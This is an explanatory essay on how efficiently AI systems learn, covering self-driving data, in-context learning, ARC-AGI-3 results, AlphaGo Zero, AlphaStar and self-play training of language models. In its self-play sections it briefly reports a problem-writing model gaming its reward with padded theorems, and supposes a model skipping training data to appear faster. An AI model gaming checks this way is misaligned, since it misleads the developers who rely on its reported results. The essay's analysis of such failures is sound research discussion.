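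Dreamer 4 was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft after training only on recordings of people playing. Finding one can take over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 outperformed OpenAI's earlier program, VPT, with a hundredth of the data. Even when the players' actions were recorded for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it learned most of what it could have learned about their effects. But it found a diamond in only 0.7% of its one-hour attempts, while experienced players take about 20 minutes to find one. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds without recordings of people playing, but took up to 100 million steps in the game.

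These programs would look much less efficient if we counted imagined practice as data. Counting it would be reasonable in a comparison with the brain, because a person can't mentally rehearse millions of games during two hours of play. But the distinction between real and imagined practice matters a lot for how fast AI can improve, because imagined practice needs computing power, and a company can buy more of that without waiting for new real-world examples.

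### Teenagers and self-driving cars

Learning to drive is the most popular example of human sample efficiency, but it is one of the hardest to interpret. Patel writes that a teenager can learn in about 20 hours. By the end of June 2026, the cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 271.3 million miles for its passenger service without a human driver. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 11 million hours, or more than 500,000 times the teenager's practice.

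But a 16-year-old has already spent about 93,000 waking hours learning how objects and people move. Counting those hours, Waymo's total is only about 120 times larger. Patel, who also counts Tesla, estimates that the companies have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even with childhood included.

Waymo's cars drove their 271.3 million miles while already in service, so the total also doesn't measure how much driving the software needed to learn. It leaves out the company's earlier testing and simulations. The resulting skill is different too. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, a much higher standard than a new driver's. But Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, while a teenager can drive in an unfamiliar town.

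Part of the gap may come from the limited memory of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes, enough for at most 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. If driving follows something like the Chinchilla law, a network this small needs far more data than a large one to reach the same level of skill, and above some level no amount of data will be enough. Both companies already train their software in learned simulations, so a lack of simulated practice can't be the main explanation.

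This is plausible but untested. A company could train a much larger network in a data center, give it a broad education from videos and games, and see whether it learned to drive in a simulator after 20 or 30 hours. No company has publicly shown that this works. Until one does, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to small computers and how much to worse learning.

Safety also adds to the miles a self-driving car needs. Hafner and colleagues point out that letting a partly trained system act in the real world is often unsafe, so a self-driving car can't learn by crashing as an Atari program does. A company also needs statistical proof that its cars are safe, which we don't ask of teenagers. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A self-driving car that was exactly as dangerous would still have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without one. Even a perfect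 driver would therefore need about 300 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than people.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

No one seems to have published a measurement of how the training sample efficiency of frontier language models has changed over time. Patel doubts that it has improved much. The closest evidence is about computing. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. We can't convert these figures into numbers of examples, because developers can save computing by making a model smaller as well as by training it on less text. The gains may also differ for large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that some improvements save far more computing at large scale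 than at small scale.

Atari games provide a better record, because researchers have tested many programs on them with the same two hours of play. On Wang and colleagues' scale, where 1 is the human score, the median score rose from 0.14 for a program from 2019 to 1.09 for one from 2021 and 1.29 for one from 2024.

Premise 1 is therefore still true of frontier language models, but it isn't true of every skill, and 50,000 is a poor estimate of how much worse machines are at learning. That figure also reflects people's prior knowledge, companies' preference for small models, and the much wider range of subjects a model learns. Dubey and colleagues' game, where the gap fell to 600 and might have fallen to about 100, suggests that a large gap can remain after we allow for some of these effects. But the Atari results show that a gap can close quickly when researchers try to close it, which is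 a reason to doubt Premise 5.

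## Pretraining and learning from examples in the prompt

The 2010s argument was mostly about labelled examples, and pretraining removed the need for most of the labels. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each next word of a text, so a 1,000-word article provides about 1,000 examples that nobody has to label. These examples teach more than vocabulary. A model that can finish "The French word for dog is" has learned a little French, and one that can predict the last line of a worked sum may have learned to add.

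Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder measured how many labels this could save in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018). They trained a network to predict Wikipedia text, then trained it further to classify film reviews as positive or negative, or news stories by topic. When the network also trained on unlabelled reviews or stories, it needed only 100 labelled examples to match a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews or 5,000 labelled stories. Pretraining takes a huge amount of text, but a developer has to do it only once for many tasks, and people had already written the text for other reasons.

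Companies still pay for human labels to correct pretrained models. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet writes that over 25,000 people work full time reviewing language models' failures and suggesting better answers.

### GPT-3

Howard and Ruder still had to adjust the network's weights for each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a large enough model often did not need this adjustment. They put solved examples, usually 10 to 100, in the prompt of their model GPT-3 and asked it to continue the pattern.

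On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per test. BERT-Large, an earlier Google model, averaged 69.0 after extra training on about 125,000 labelled examples from the same tests. GPT-3 beat that score with fewer than eight examples per test. The best specially trained systems were still far ahead, at 89.0.

Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on tasks it was unlikely to have seen in its training data. In one, they inserted random punctuation and spaces between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 got 8% right from an instruction alone and 67% after seeing examples. But when a word was spelled backwards, it could almost never recover the original, however many examples it saw. It solved 80% of three-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones.

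Marcus had written two years earlier that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition. GPT-3 could do this, at least in simple cases. Brown and colleagues gave it a few demonstrations with other made-up words, then defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something. GPT-3 wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed" at each other for several minutes.

### From the prompt to the answer

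Suppose a prompt contains these four lines, in a notation invented for the occasion:

3 ◊ 4 = 10

5 ◊ 1 = 11

2 ◊ 6 = 10

6 ◊ 2 =

The rule is to double the first number and add the second, so the answer is 14. The model begins by turning each token into a long list of numbers, called its activations, which then pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, a calculation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the last "=", the model gives every earlier token a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the tokens' information in those proportions. With only three earlier tokens and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first would get a share of:

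e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 0.79

The other two would split the rest. The layer then transforms the mixture and passes it on. After enough layers, the activations at the last "=" can encode something like "double the first number and add the second", and later layers can apply this to 6 and 2.

None of this changes the weights. If the user deletes the three solved lines, the model no longer knows what ◊ means.

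Three examples are enough here only because the model has already learned to multiply and add. If the rule has the form xa + yb + c, the three examples determine that x is 2, y is 1 and c is 0. Without an assumption like this, infinitely many rules would fit the examples.

### How the model finds the rule

The simplest explanation is copying. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described how pairs of attention heads, the separate attention calculations within each layer, can copy from earlier text. One head records, at each token, which token came before it. A head in a later layer finds an earlier appearance of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned someone called Vexlar Quonk, the next "Vexlar" makes "Quonk" more likely, even if neither name was in the training data.

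Olsson and colleagues found that small models formed these heads during the same short period of training in which they became much better at using context. Removing the heads took away most of that ability. For large models, the evidence was only correlational. Exact copying also can't produce the answer to 6 ◊ 2, since 14 appears nowhere in the prompt.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, 2025) examined 12 language models and compared copying heads with heads that encode which task the examples have in common. The task-encoding heads mattered more for learning from examples, especially in larger models. Many of them had been copying heads earlier in training.

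Another explanation is that the model performs a kind of Bayesian inference. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues argued that a model has to infer a document's hidden topic to predict its next word, and that it uses the examples in a prompt as clues in the same way. Suppose the model starts with four equally likely rules for ◊: 2a + b, a + b + 3, ab − 2, and "always 10". All four give 10 for 3 ◊ 4, so the first example leaves them equally likely. Only 2a + b gives 11 for 5 ◊ 1, so the second example rules out the other three. Real models only approximate this. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes (2024) tested several large language models against conditions that every Bayesian learner must meet, and found violations.

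A model might instead run a small training process inside its activations. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, the method developers use to train the weights through small corrections. For ◊, the process could start from the guess 0a + 0b. With a step size of 0.01, the first correction changes the guess to 1.05a + 1.11b, which gives 8.5 for 6 ◊ 2. The next correction raises the answer to 10.9, and further ones approach 14. Small models trained on such problems behaved much like gradient descent. But Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi (2024) found that a real language model responded differently from gradient descent to the order of the examples.

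In *Learning without training* (2025), Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google proved a more limited result. For any given question, adding context to the prompt has the same effect on a layer's output as leaving the context out and slightly changing the weights that follow attention. Suppose attention outputs a single number, 2 without the context and 2.5 with it, and the next weight is 3. The context raises the result from 6 to 7.5, and changing the weight to 3.75 would do the same without the context. For another question, the context might raise attention's output from 4 to 4.5, which is equivalent to changing the weight to 3.375. Because each question requires a different change, a developer can't make the lesson permanent just by saving one of them.

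### Learning a game without the rules

Nobody could be sure how many tasks similar to GPT-3's tests were in its training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tried to avoid this problem with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple games on a grid of colored cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. The games draw only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

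The score depends on how many actions the player needs, so it is close to a direct measure of sample efficiency. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is:

(h / a)²

A model that uses twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%. Thinking between actions doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched people on the first of five levels and failed the rest would score 1/15, or 6.7%.

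When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. A score that low means models finished almost no levels, rather than finishing them slowly. They improved quickly from the summer onwards. The standard setup in the table lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The developer's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

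| Model | Score reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% in November. If GPT-6.2 Astra finished every level, its score of 70.3% would mean it used about 19% more actions than a person. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But its computing was expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, about $340 for each of the 55 games, most of which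 a person can finish in a few minutes.

### Efficient learning or practice on similar games

Some of this rise may come from training on similar tasks. The foundation thinks this happened with its two earlier tests, which used grid puzzles. Developers can ask a model to invent and solve millions of puzzles in the same style, then train on the solutions that pass a check. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the puzzles' usual color code in its reasoning, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told it the code or the name of the test. The foundation couldn't say how much this familiarity had helped.

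The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make such preparation less useful. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones use mostly different mechanics. But a developer could still generate thousands of games with hidden rules for training, and the foundation can't inspect companies' training data.

There is also evidence that models had some of the ability before their scores rose. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 from letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, with no extra training. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its best score in the standard setup. Much of the earlier failure may have come from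 not remembering what had happened in the game.

Other gains from better software are harder to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game so far, and plan with it. But their score of about 99% was on the public games, which are easier and open for anyone to study. Such scores can be misleading. The foundation had already seen Claude Opus 4.6, using software from researchers who had seen three of the public games, go from 0% to 97.1% on one unseen game and stay at 0% on another.

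No published experiment separates efficient learning from practice on similar games. Even Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), accepted that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance, and he was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games. He said the key question was how robust this ability was.

Where the ability came from matters less for Premise 2. A model that had practiced on a million invented games would still learn each new one in about as few moves as a person, so a great deal of what it learned would carry over to new games. The practice would matter if the model needed another million examples to learn the next kind of skill, such as negotiating or designing experiments.

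### Whether models only retrieve what they have stored

Chollet makes a deeper objection in *Deep Learning with Python*, arguing that language models don't learn new skills from a prompt. In his view, a model stores millions of small text-processing programs during training and the prompt only selects one, so success depends on how familiar a problem is rather than how hard it is. For example, early ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because its training data so often included the trick question in which both weights are one kilo. Chollet adds that even very large models get only about 70% of long additions right, and do better with common digits, which suggests that they are guessing from similar sums.

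In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers on problems like the ◊ example, in which each prompt had its own hidden multipliers. When the training data contained few sets of multipliers, the model behaved as if it were choosing among the sets it had stored, as Chollet describes, and did badly on new ones. With enough sets in the data, it solved problems with multipliers it had never seen, almost as well as the best possible method. The experiment used small networks and one type of problem, so it shows that a transformer can learn a general procedure, but it doesn't show how often language models do.

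Lee and colleagues (2026) found a hint that such procedures can carry over between very different subjects. According to an essay that Byrnes criticized in its comments, they trained a model on 160 million tokens of changing grid patterns before teaching it any language, with a new random rule for each sequence. The model then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, a modest saving. Training on the grids first worked better than training first on ten times as much web text. Most of the benefit disappeared if they reset the attention weights, so the model had apparently learned something about how to find rules in its context.

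Chollet could reply that "find the rule" is just one more stored program. But if that program can find new rules from a few examples, the model doesn't need a large set of examples for each rule, and Premise 2 still fails.

He wrote this criticism before the 2026 results, and his foundation's view is now more mixed. *ARC-AGI-3* repeats that language models without step-by-step reasoning mostly retrieve patterns, but says reasoning models have some ability to handle new problems. In April, it still said this ability depended on how much a model already knew about a subject and on whether answers could be checked exactly. The later scores count against the strongest form of this claim, because the games need so little prior knowledge. The foundation is now planning ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether a model can invent new ideas.

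### Remembering the lesson

A person who learns what ◊ means today may still know it next month, but a language model has to reread the examples every time. Rereading takes computation, and the prompt can hold only a limited amount. Byrnes cites continual learning as one reason he doubts that the brain is just a very large language model.

Written notes are the simplest remedy, and thousands of copies of a model can share them. But notes leave things out. On ARC-AGI-3, the same models scored 30 to 48 points lower when they had to rely on their own notes than when their earlier reasoning was preserved.

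A developer can also train the model on the new material, but a model often learns less from training on a text than it can infer when the text is in its prompt. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". If the composer's name always came first in training, the models couldn't name the piece's composer. They could when the fact was in the prompt.

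Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues tried to get around this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model rewrote each passage as a list of implications, trained on the list, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. After the model had practiced writing more useful lists, accuracy reached 47.0%. But as the model learned more passages, it gradually forgot earlier ones.

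Changing the weights works better when it doesn't matter what the model forgets. In a method called test-time training, a program briefly trains a network on the few examples in a puzzle before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* credits this method with the rise to 53.5% in the foundation's 2024 contest. CompressARC, one of the winning papers in 2025, used no pretraining. It trained a new network with 76,000 weights on each puzzle and solved 20% of the puzzles in the original test, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming GPU. So a neural network can sometimes learn a rule from a handful of examples with no other data, though it has to start again for the next puzzle.

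Premise 2 is false as written. Pretrained models learn many new tasks from a few examples or a definition, and by late 2026 they could learn unfamiliar games about as quickly as people. A weaker version, in which each broad family of skills needs its own large training set, is still plausible. Patel's account of companies hiring hundreds of experts for each office skill supports it, as does the limited carry-over from reinforcement learning that Forethought describes.

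The weaker version slows self-improvement much less than the original. In the earlier example, a system needed 100,000 examples for each of ten research skills and took almost three years. If the ten skills belong to two families, and the system can learn the other skills in each family from examples in its prompt, learning all ten takes 200 days. The system would still have to keep notes on what it had learned from its prompt until its developer trained the next version of the system.

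## Self-play and answers a machine can check

Premise 3 is that a system must get its examples from people or from contact with the world, no faster than these can supply them. The clearest early evidence against it came from the board game Go.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo began by studying 30 million moves from games by human experts, then improved by playing against itself, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The new program used no human games and started with only the rules of Go and a network with random weights.

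For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search program uses these outputs to look ahead. It runs 1,600 short simulations, mostly along promising lines of play, and the network evaluates the new position at the end of each. The search spends more simulations on moves that keep leading to good positions.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that A loses some stones a few moves later, so it runs 400 simulations of A, 1,120 of B and 80 of C, or 25%, 70% and 5% of the total. These shares are usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities because they take into account what happens after each move.

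Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss, plus a small penalty for large weights:

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

Here z is 1 if the player won the game and −1 if not, and v is the network's forecast of z. For each move, π is the search's share and p is the network's probability. In the example, the move part of the loss starts at 1.09 and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. The next search starts from the improved network, so it finds better moves, which the network then learns to imitate. The rules of Go determine who won, so no person has to judge.

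### Millions of games in three days

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, roughly 19 a second. A person playing two-hour games day and night would need about 1,100 years to play as many. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

So AlphaGo Zero learned extremely fast even though it needed a huge amount of data. Its inefficiency also showed in how late it learned about ladders, a simple pattern of repeated threats that can run across the whole board. Beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only after much subtler ideas.

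Silver and colleagues also trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games. They compared programs by Elo rating, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The new program reached 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the one that had beaten Lee Sedol and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, a later version that had also learned from human games. Most of the new program's strength came from searching ahead, since its network alone was rated only 3,055.

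Self-play gave better training data for Go than human games did. Silver and colleagues trained a network similar to AlphaGo Zero's to imitate expert moves. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

None of this was recursive self-improvement, because AlphaGo Zero got better at Go but not at designing programs that learn. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in MIRI's reply to Chollet, but asked why self-play couldn't also teach general problem-solving, since "human civilization taught itself by a certain sort of self-play". One possible answer is that people had to test their ideas against the world, which took thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could finish a 200-move game in 80 seconds at 0.4 seconds a move.

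### StarCraft and its human players

DeepMind's next major game, StarCraft II, was harder to learn without people. Players manage armies of different units, can't see everything their opponent is doing, and have about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will probably lose if it experiments with aircraft, because aircraft help only after a long and precise series of actions. So it may never discover how useful they are.

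In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues dealt with this by first training their program, AlphaStar, to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players, and after 44 days of reinforcement learning it was above 99.8%. In a simplified setup, the full version was rated 1,540, the version with no human data was rated 149, and the game's own "very easy" computer opponent was rated 418.

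Self-play can also go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player could switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without ever getting better. To prevent this, Vinyals and colleagues kept old versions of AlphaStar as opponents and trained other programs specifically to find its weaknesses. In all, they trained 12 programs at once. Each processed about 50,000 steps a second, used each step twice, and waited an average of 0.37 seconds of game time between steps. This allows an estimate of how much they played:

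50,000 / 2 × 0.37 = 9,250 seconds of play per second

9,250 × 44 days × 12 programs ≈ 13,400 years

That is about 1,100 years of play for each program. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) quotes DeepMind's figure for an earlier version, which was up to 200 years for each program in 14 days.

AlphaStar needed human games, which supports the part of Premise 3 about where examples come from. It doesn't support the part about pace, because DeepMind used games that players had already recorded for other reasons and didn't have to wait for anyone to play.

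### Scoring a language model's attempts

The same approach can work for language models if a program can score their answers. The model attempts a problem many times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The program might compare the final answer to a math problem with the correct one, or run tests on code. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes this kind of training as a way to produce synthetic data, because it uses computing power to find good examples for the model to imitate.

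Some problems are much harder than others, so a raw score doesn't tell the training program how good an attempt was. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 2.6, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight had succeeded, or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model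 would learn nothing from the problem.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes using GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it no examples of human reasoning. They used simple rules to score whether its final answer was right and whether it had separated its reasoning from its answer. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%.

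During training, the model began to write much longer solutions, check its own work and try other methods. No one had shown it how to do this, although its pretraining data may have included people doing it. It also sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning.

R1-Zero learned without human solutions, but people still supplied the questions and the correct answers. Guo and colleagues concluded that training like this depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power.

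### The first success

The model also has to succeed sometimes. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If the chance per attempt drops to 1 in a million, that figure falls to 0.1%. More computing can partly make up for this, but the model would need a million attempts to get back to 63%.

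Reinforcement learning became very useful for language models after pretraining had improved, because it needs some successes to learn from. A network with random weights would almost never write a working program by chance, so it would have almost none. Pretraining on human text raises the success rate enough for the model to start learning from its own attempts.

Easier problems can also help. Suppose a proof has six steps, and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If someone turns each step into a separate problem, the model will solve each one about once in ten attempts. Once practice has raised its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the whole proof 53% of the time. Writing these problems would take people a long time, so researchers have tried to get models to write them.

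### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to set programming problems and to solve them. Each problem has a program, an input and an output, one of which is hidden. For example, the program might double a number and add 3, so an input of 5 gives 13. The model might have to predict the output, find an input that gives 13, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. The system finds the correct output by running the program, so the model can set problems it can't yet solve.

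The model earns a reward for setting problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. The reward is zero if it always or never solves the problem, and otherwise 1 − s, where s is the fraction of its attempts that succeed. A problem it solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues gave the model only one example at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged.

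After this training, a model with 7 billion weights averaged 50.4 on tests of coding and mathematics, up from 40.2. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the practice problems involved code. The best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected averaged 48.6 across both subjects.

The gain depended on the original model, however. It was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. For a model from Meta's Llama family, it was only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points that training on human problems had produced. The "zero" in *Absolute Zero* refers only to this stage of training, because all these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code.

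Training like this often stops working after a while. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied why, using mathematical problems that Lean could check. The part of the system that wrote problems was rewarded for difficult but solvable ones, and it learned to game this reward. Over 80% of its theorems ended in several statements joined by "or", and their conclusions grew to almost ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these theorems, but this didn't help it with the problems the researchers cared about.

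Bailey and colleagues changed the system so that the problem-writer had to produce a simpler, related problem for each target problem still unsolved. They also added a third copy of the original model, called the Guide, which scored each new problem for relevance and clarity. The problem-writer's reward was the problem's difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score, so a difficult but pointless problem brought very little reward.

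The system worked on 3,323 problems. After 200 rounds, its model with 7 billion weights had solved more of them than a related model with 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem. A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model is more informative. The ordinary method left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million attempts. The new system eventually solved almost 10% of these, though it took up to 8 million attempts.

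These gains levelled off too. A curve fitted to the results suggests that the system would never solve more than about 67% of the problems. People also did more than supply the original problems. Bailey and colleagues looked for flaws in the output of a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize them.

The table compares the human contributions in these systems.

| System | What people supplied | Who set the practice | What scored it |
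|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go | The program, by playing itself | Rules of Go |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 recorded games | The 12 programs and their earlier versions | Result of the game |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretraining text, questions and answers | People | Answer matching and code tests |
| Absolute Zero | Pretraining text and one trivial program | The model | Running the code |
| Bailey and colleagues' system | Pretraining text, 3,323 problems and the Guide's instructions | People and the model | Lean |

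We don't know whether better methods could avoid these plateaus. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves that the number of theorems a system has proved can grow exponentially if the theorems are closely enough connected and certain other conditions hold. In practice, though, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that such systems often produce more data without giving the model more to learn. The paper suggests making the model larger as it improves and giving it new outside sources of problems. Using outside sources would bring back some dependence on people or the world.

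### What a correct proof tells us about training

Mathematics is unusually well suited to self-play because Lean can check any proof written in its language, and a problem-writer has to supply only a statement to prove. But a correct proof isn't evidence of how the system that found it was trained.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which was modelled on AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and trained with Lean. But when AlphaProof practiced for a particular hard problem, a version of Google's Gemini wrote the practice problems, and this version did not improve along with the solver. Bailey and colleagues tried a fixed problem-writer in their own system. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than training the problem-writer too, because the solver soon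 learned most of what it could from the fixed problem-writer's problems.

A general-purpose language model might have learned mathematics from textbooks, solutions by paid experts, practice with a checker, or all three. Its proofs are evidence for self-play only if its developer explains how much each contributed. AI's success in mathematics, which helped persuade Patel to forecast superintelligence by 2030, is therefore much better evidence of what AI can do than of how little human data it needs.

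### When the score is wrong

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. A program can check whether an essay has 500 words, but not whether its argument is good. A system called R-Zero was designed to work without such a checker by treating the model's most common answer as correct. But if a model gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its attempts, this method trains it to give that answer more often. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero stopped improving after a few rounds.

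*G-Zero* (2026) describes a method for open-ended tasks that instead uses the model's own response to hints as the score. That may improve some answers, but a score that comes entirely from the model can't reliably correct a mistake the model makes consistently. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement cites research that found self-play normally collapses when nothing ties the rewards to reality or filters out bad training data.

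Even a good checker can reward the wrong thing. If a model has to write a program from a few inputs and outputs, it can pass by listing the outputs it was given. Zhao and colleagues prevented this by testing each program on pairs the model hadn't seen. Other shortcuts are harder to predict. In one experiment in *CompassPlay* (2026), the problem-writer learned to copy the examples in its prompt, until the researchers added a reward for novelty.

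This matters for AI research because a company might reward a model for making a training program run faster. The model could find a better algorithm, or it could skip half the data. A checker that also measured the loss on unseen text would catch this shortcut, but it might miss one that did harm only in much larger models.

Skills learned from a checker may also fail to carry over to other work. In one stage of training R1, the finished version of R1-Zero, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, but the score on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to everyday requests, rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%. Later stages, which included more general data and training on human preferences, raised the AlpacaEval score to 87.6%. In *Absolute Zero*, practice in code improved performance in mathematics, but the two subjects are unusually close.

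More work may become checkable as researchers build better tests. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks that involve several apps. At the end of such a task, a program could check whether a meeting is in the right calendar without judging how the model put it there. This works for tasks with a definite end state, which include a lot of office work but not deciding whether to hold the meeting.

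### When the score is slow

A perfectly accurate score can still take too long to get. A laboratory can reliably determine how a protein folds, for example, but doing so can take months. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar methods would help with problems such as protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold later made a major advance on the problem, but it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

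AI research is faster to test than biology but slower than Go. Suppose a model practices on 1,000 research questions and makes 1,000 attempts at each, or a million experiments in all. If a company can run 1,000 experiments at a time, the practice takes about 42 days when each experiment lasts an hour and about 19 years when each lasts a week. The company could shorten this by buying more computers or running smaller experiments, but a method that works in a small model may not work in a large one.

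Premise 3 is therefore false for work that a program can score quickly and accurately. In Go, a system needed no human examples. In mathematics and programming, people still supplied the pretraining text and often the problems, but a model could then learn much from its own attempts, and its pace depended mostly on computing power. The same should be true of some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster or lowering the loss of a small model. Premise 3 still holds to some extent for choosing which ideas deserve months of work, because a program can't score that choice until the months have passed.

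## Synthetic data and distillation

Models can also learn from data that other models produce, even where there is no game to win and no program to check the answers. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Synthetic data is the broader term for training data that comes from a model or a program instead of from people or the world. If such data is good enough, Premise 3 fails in many more areas than games and mathematics, because a computer can produce examples far faster than people can write them.

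### More than a label

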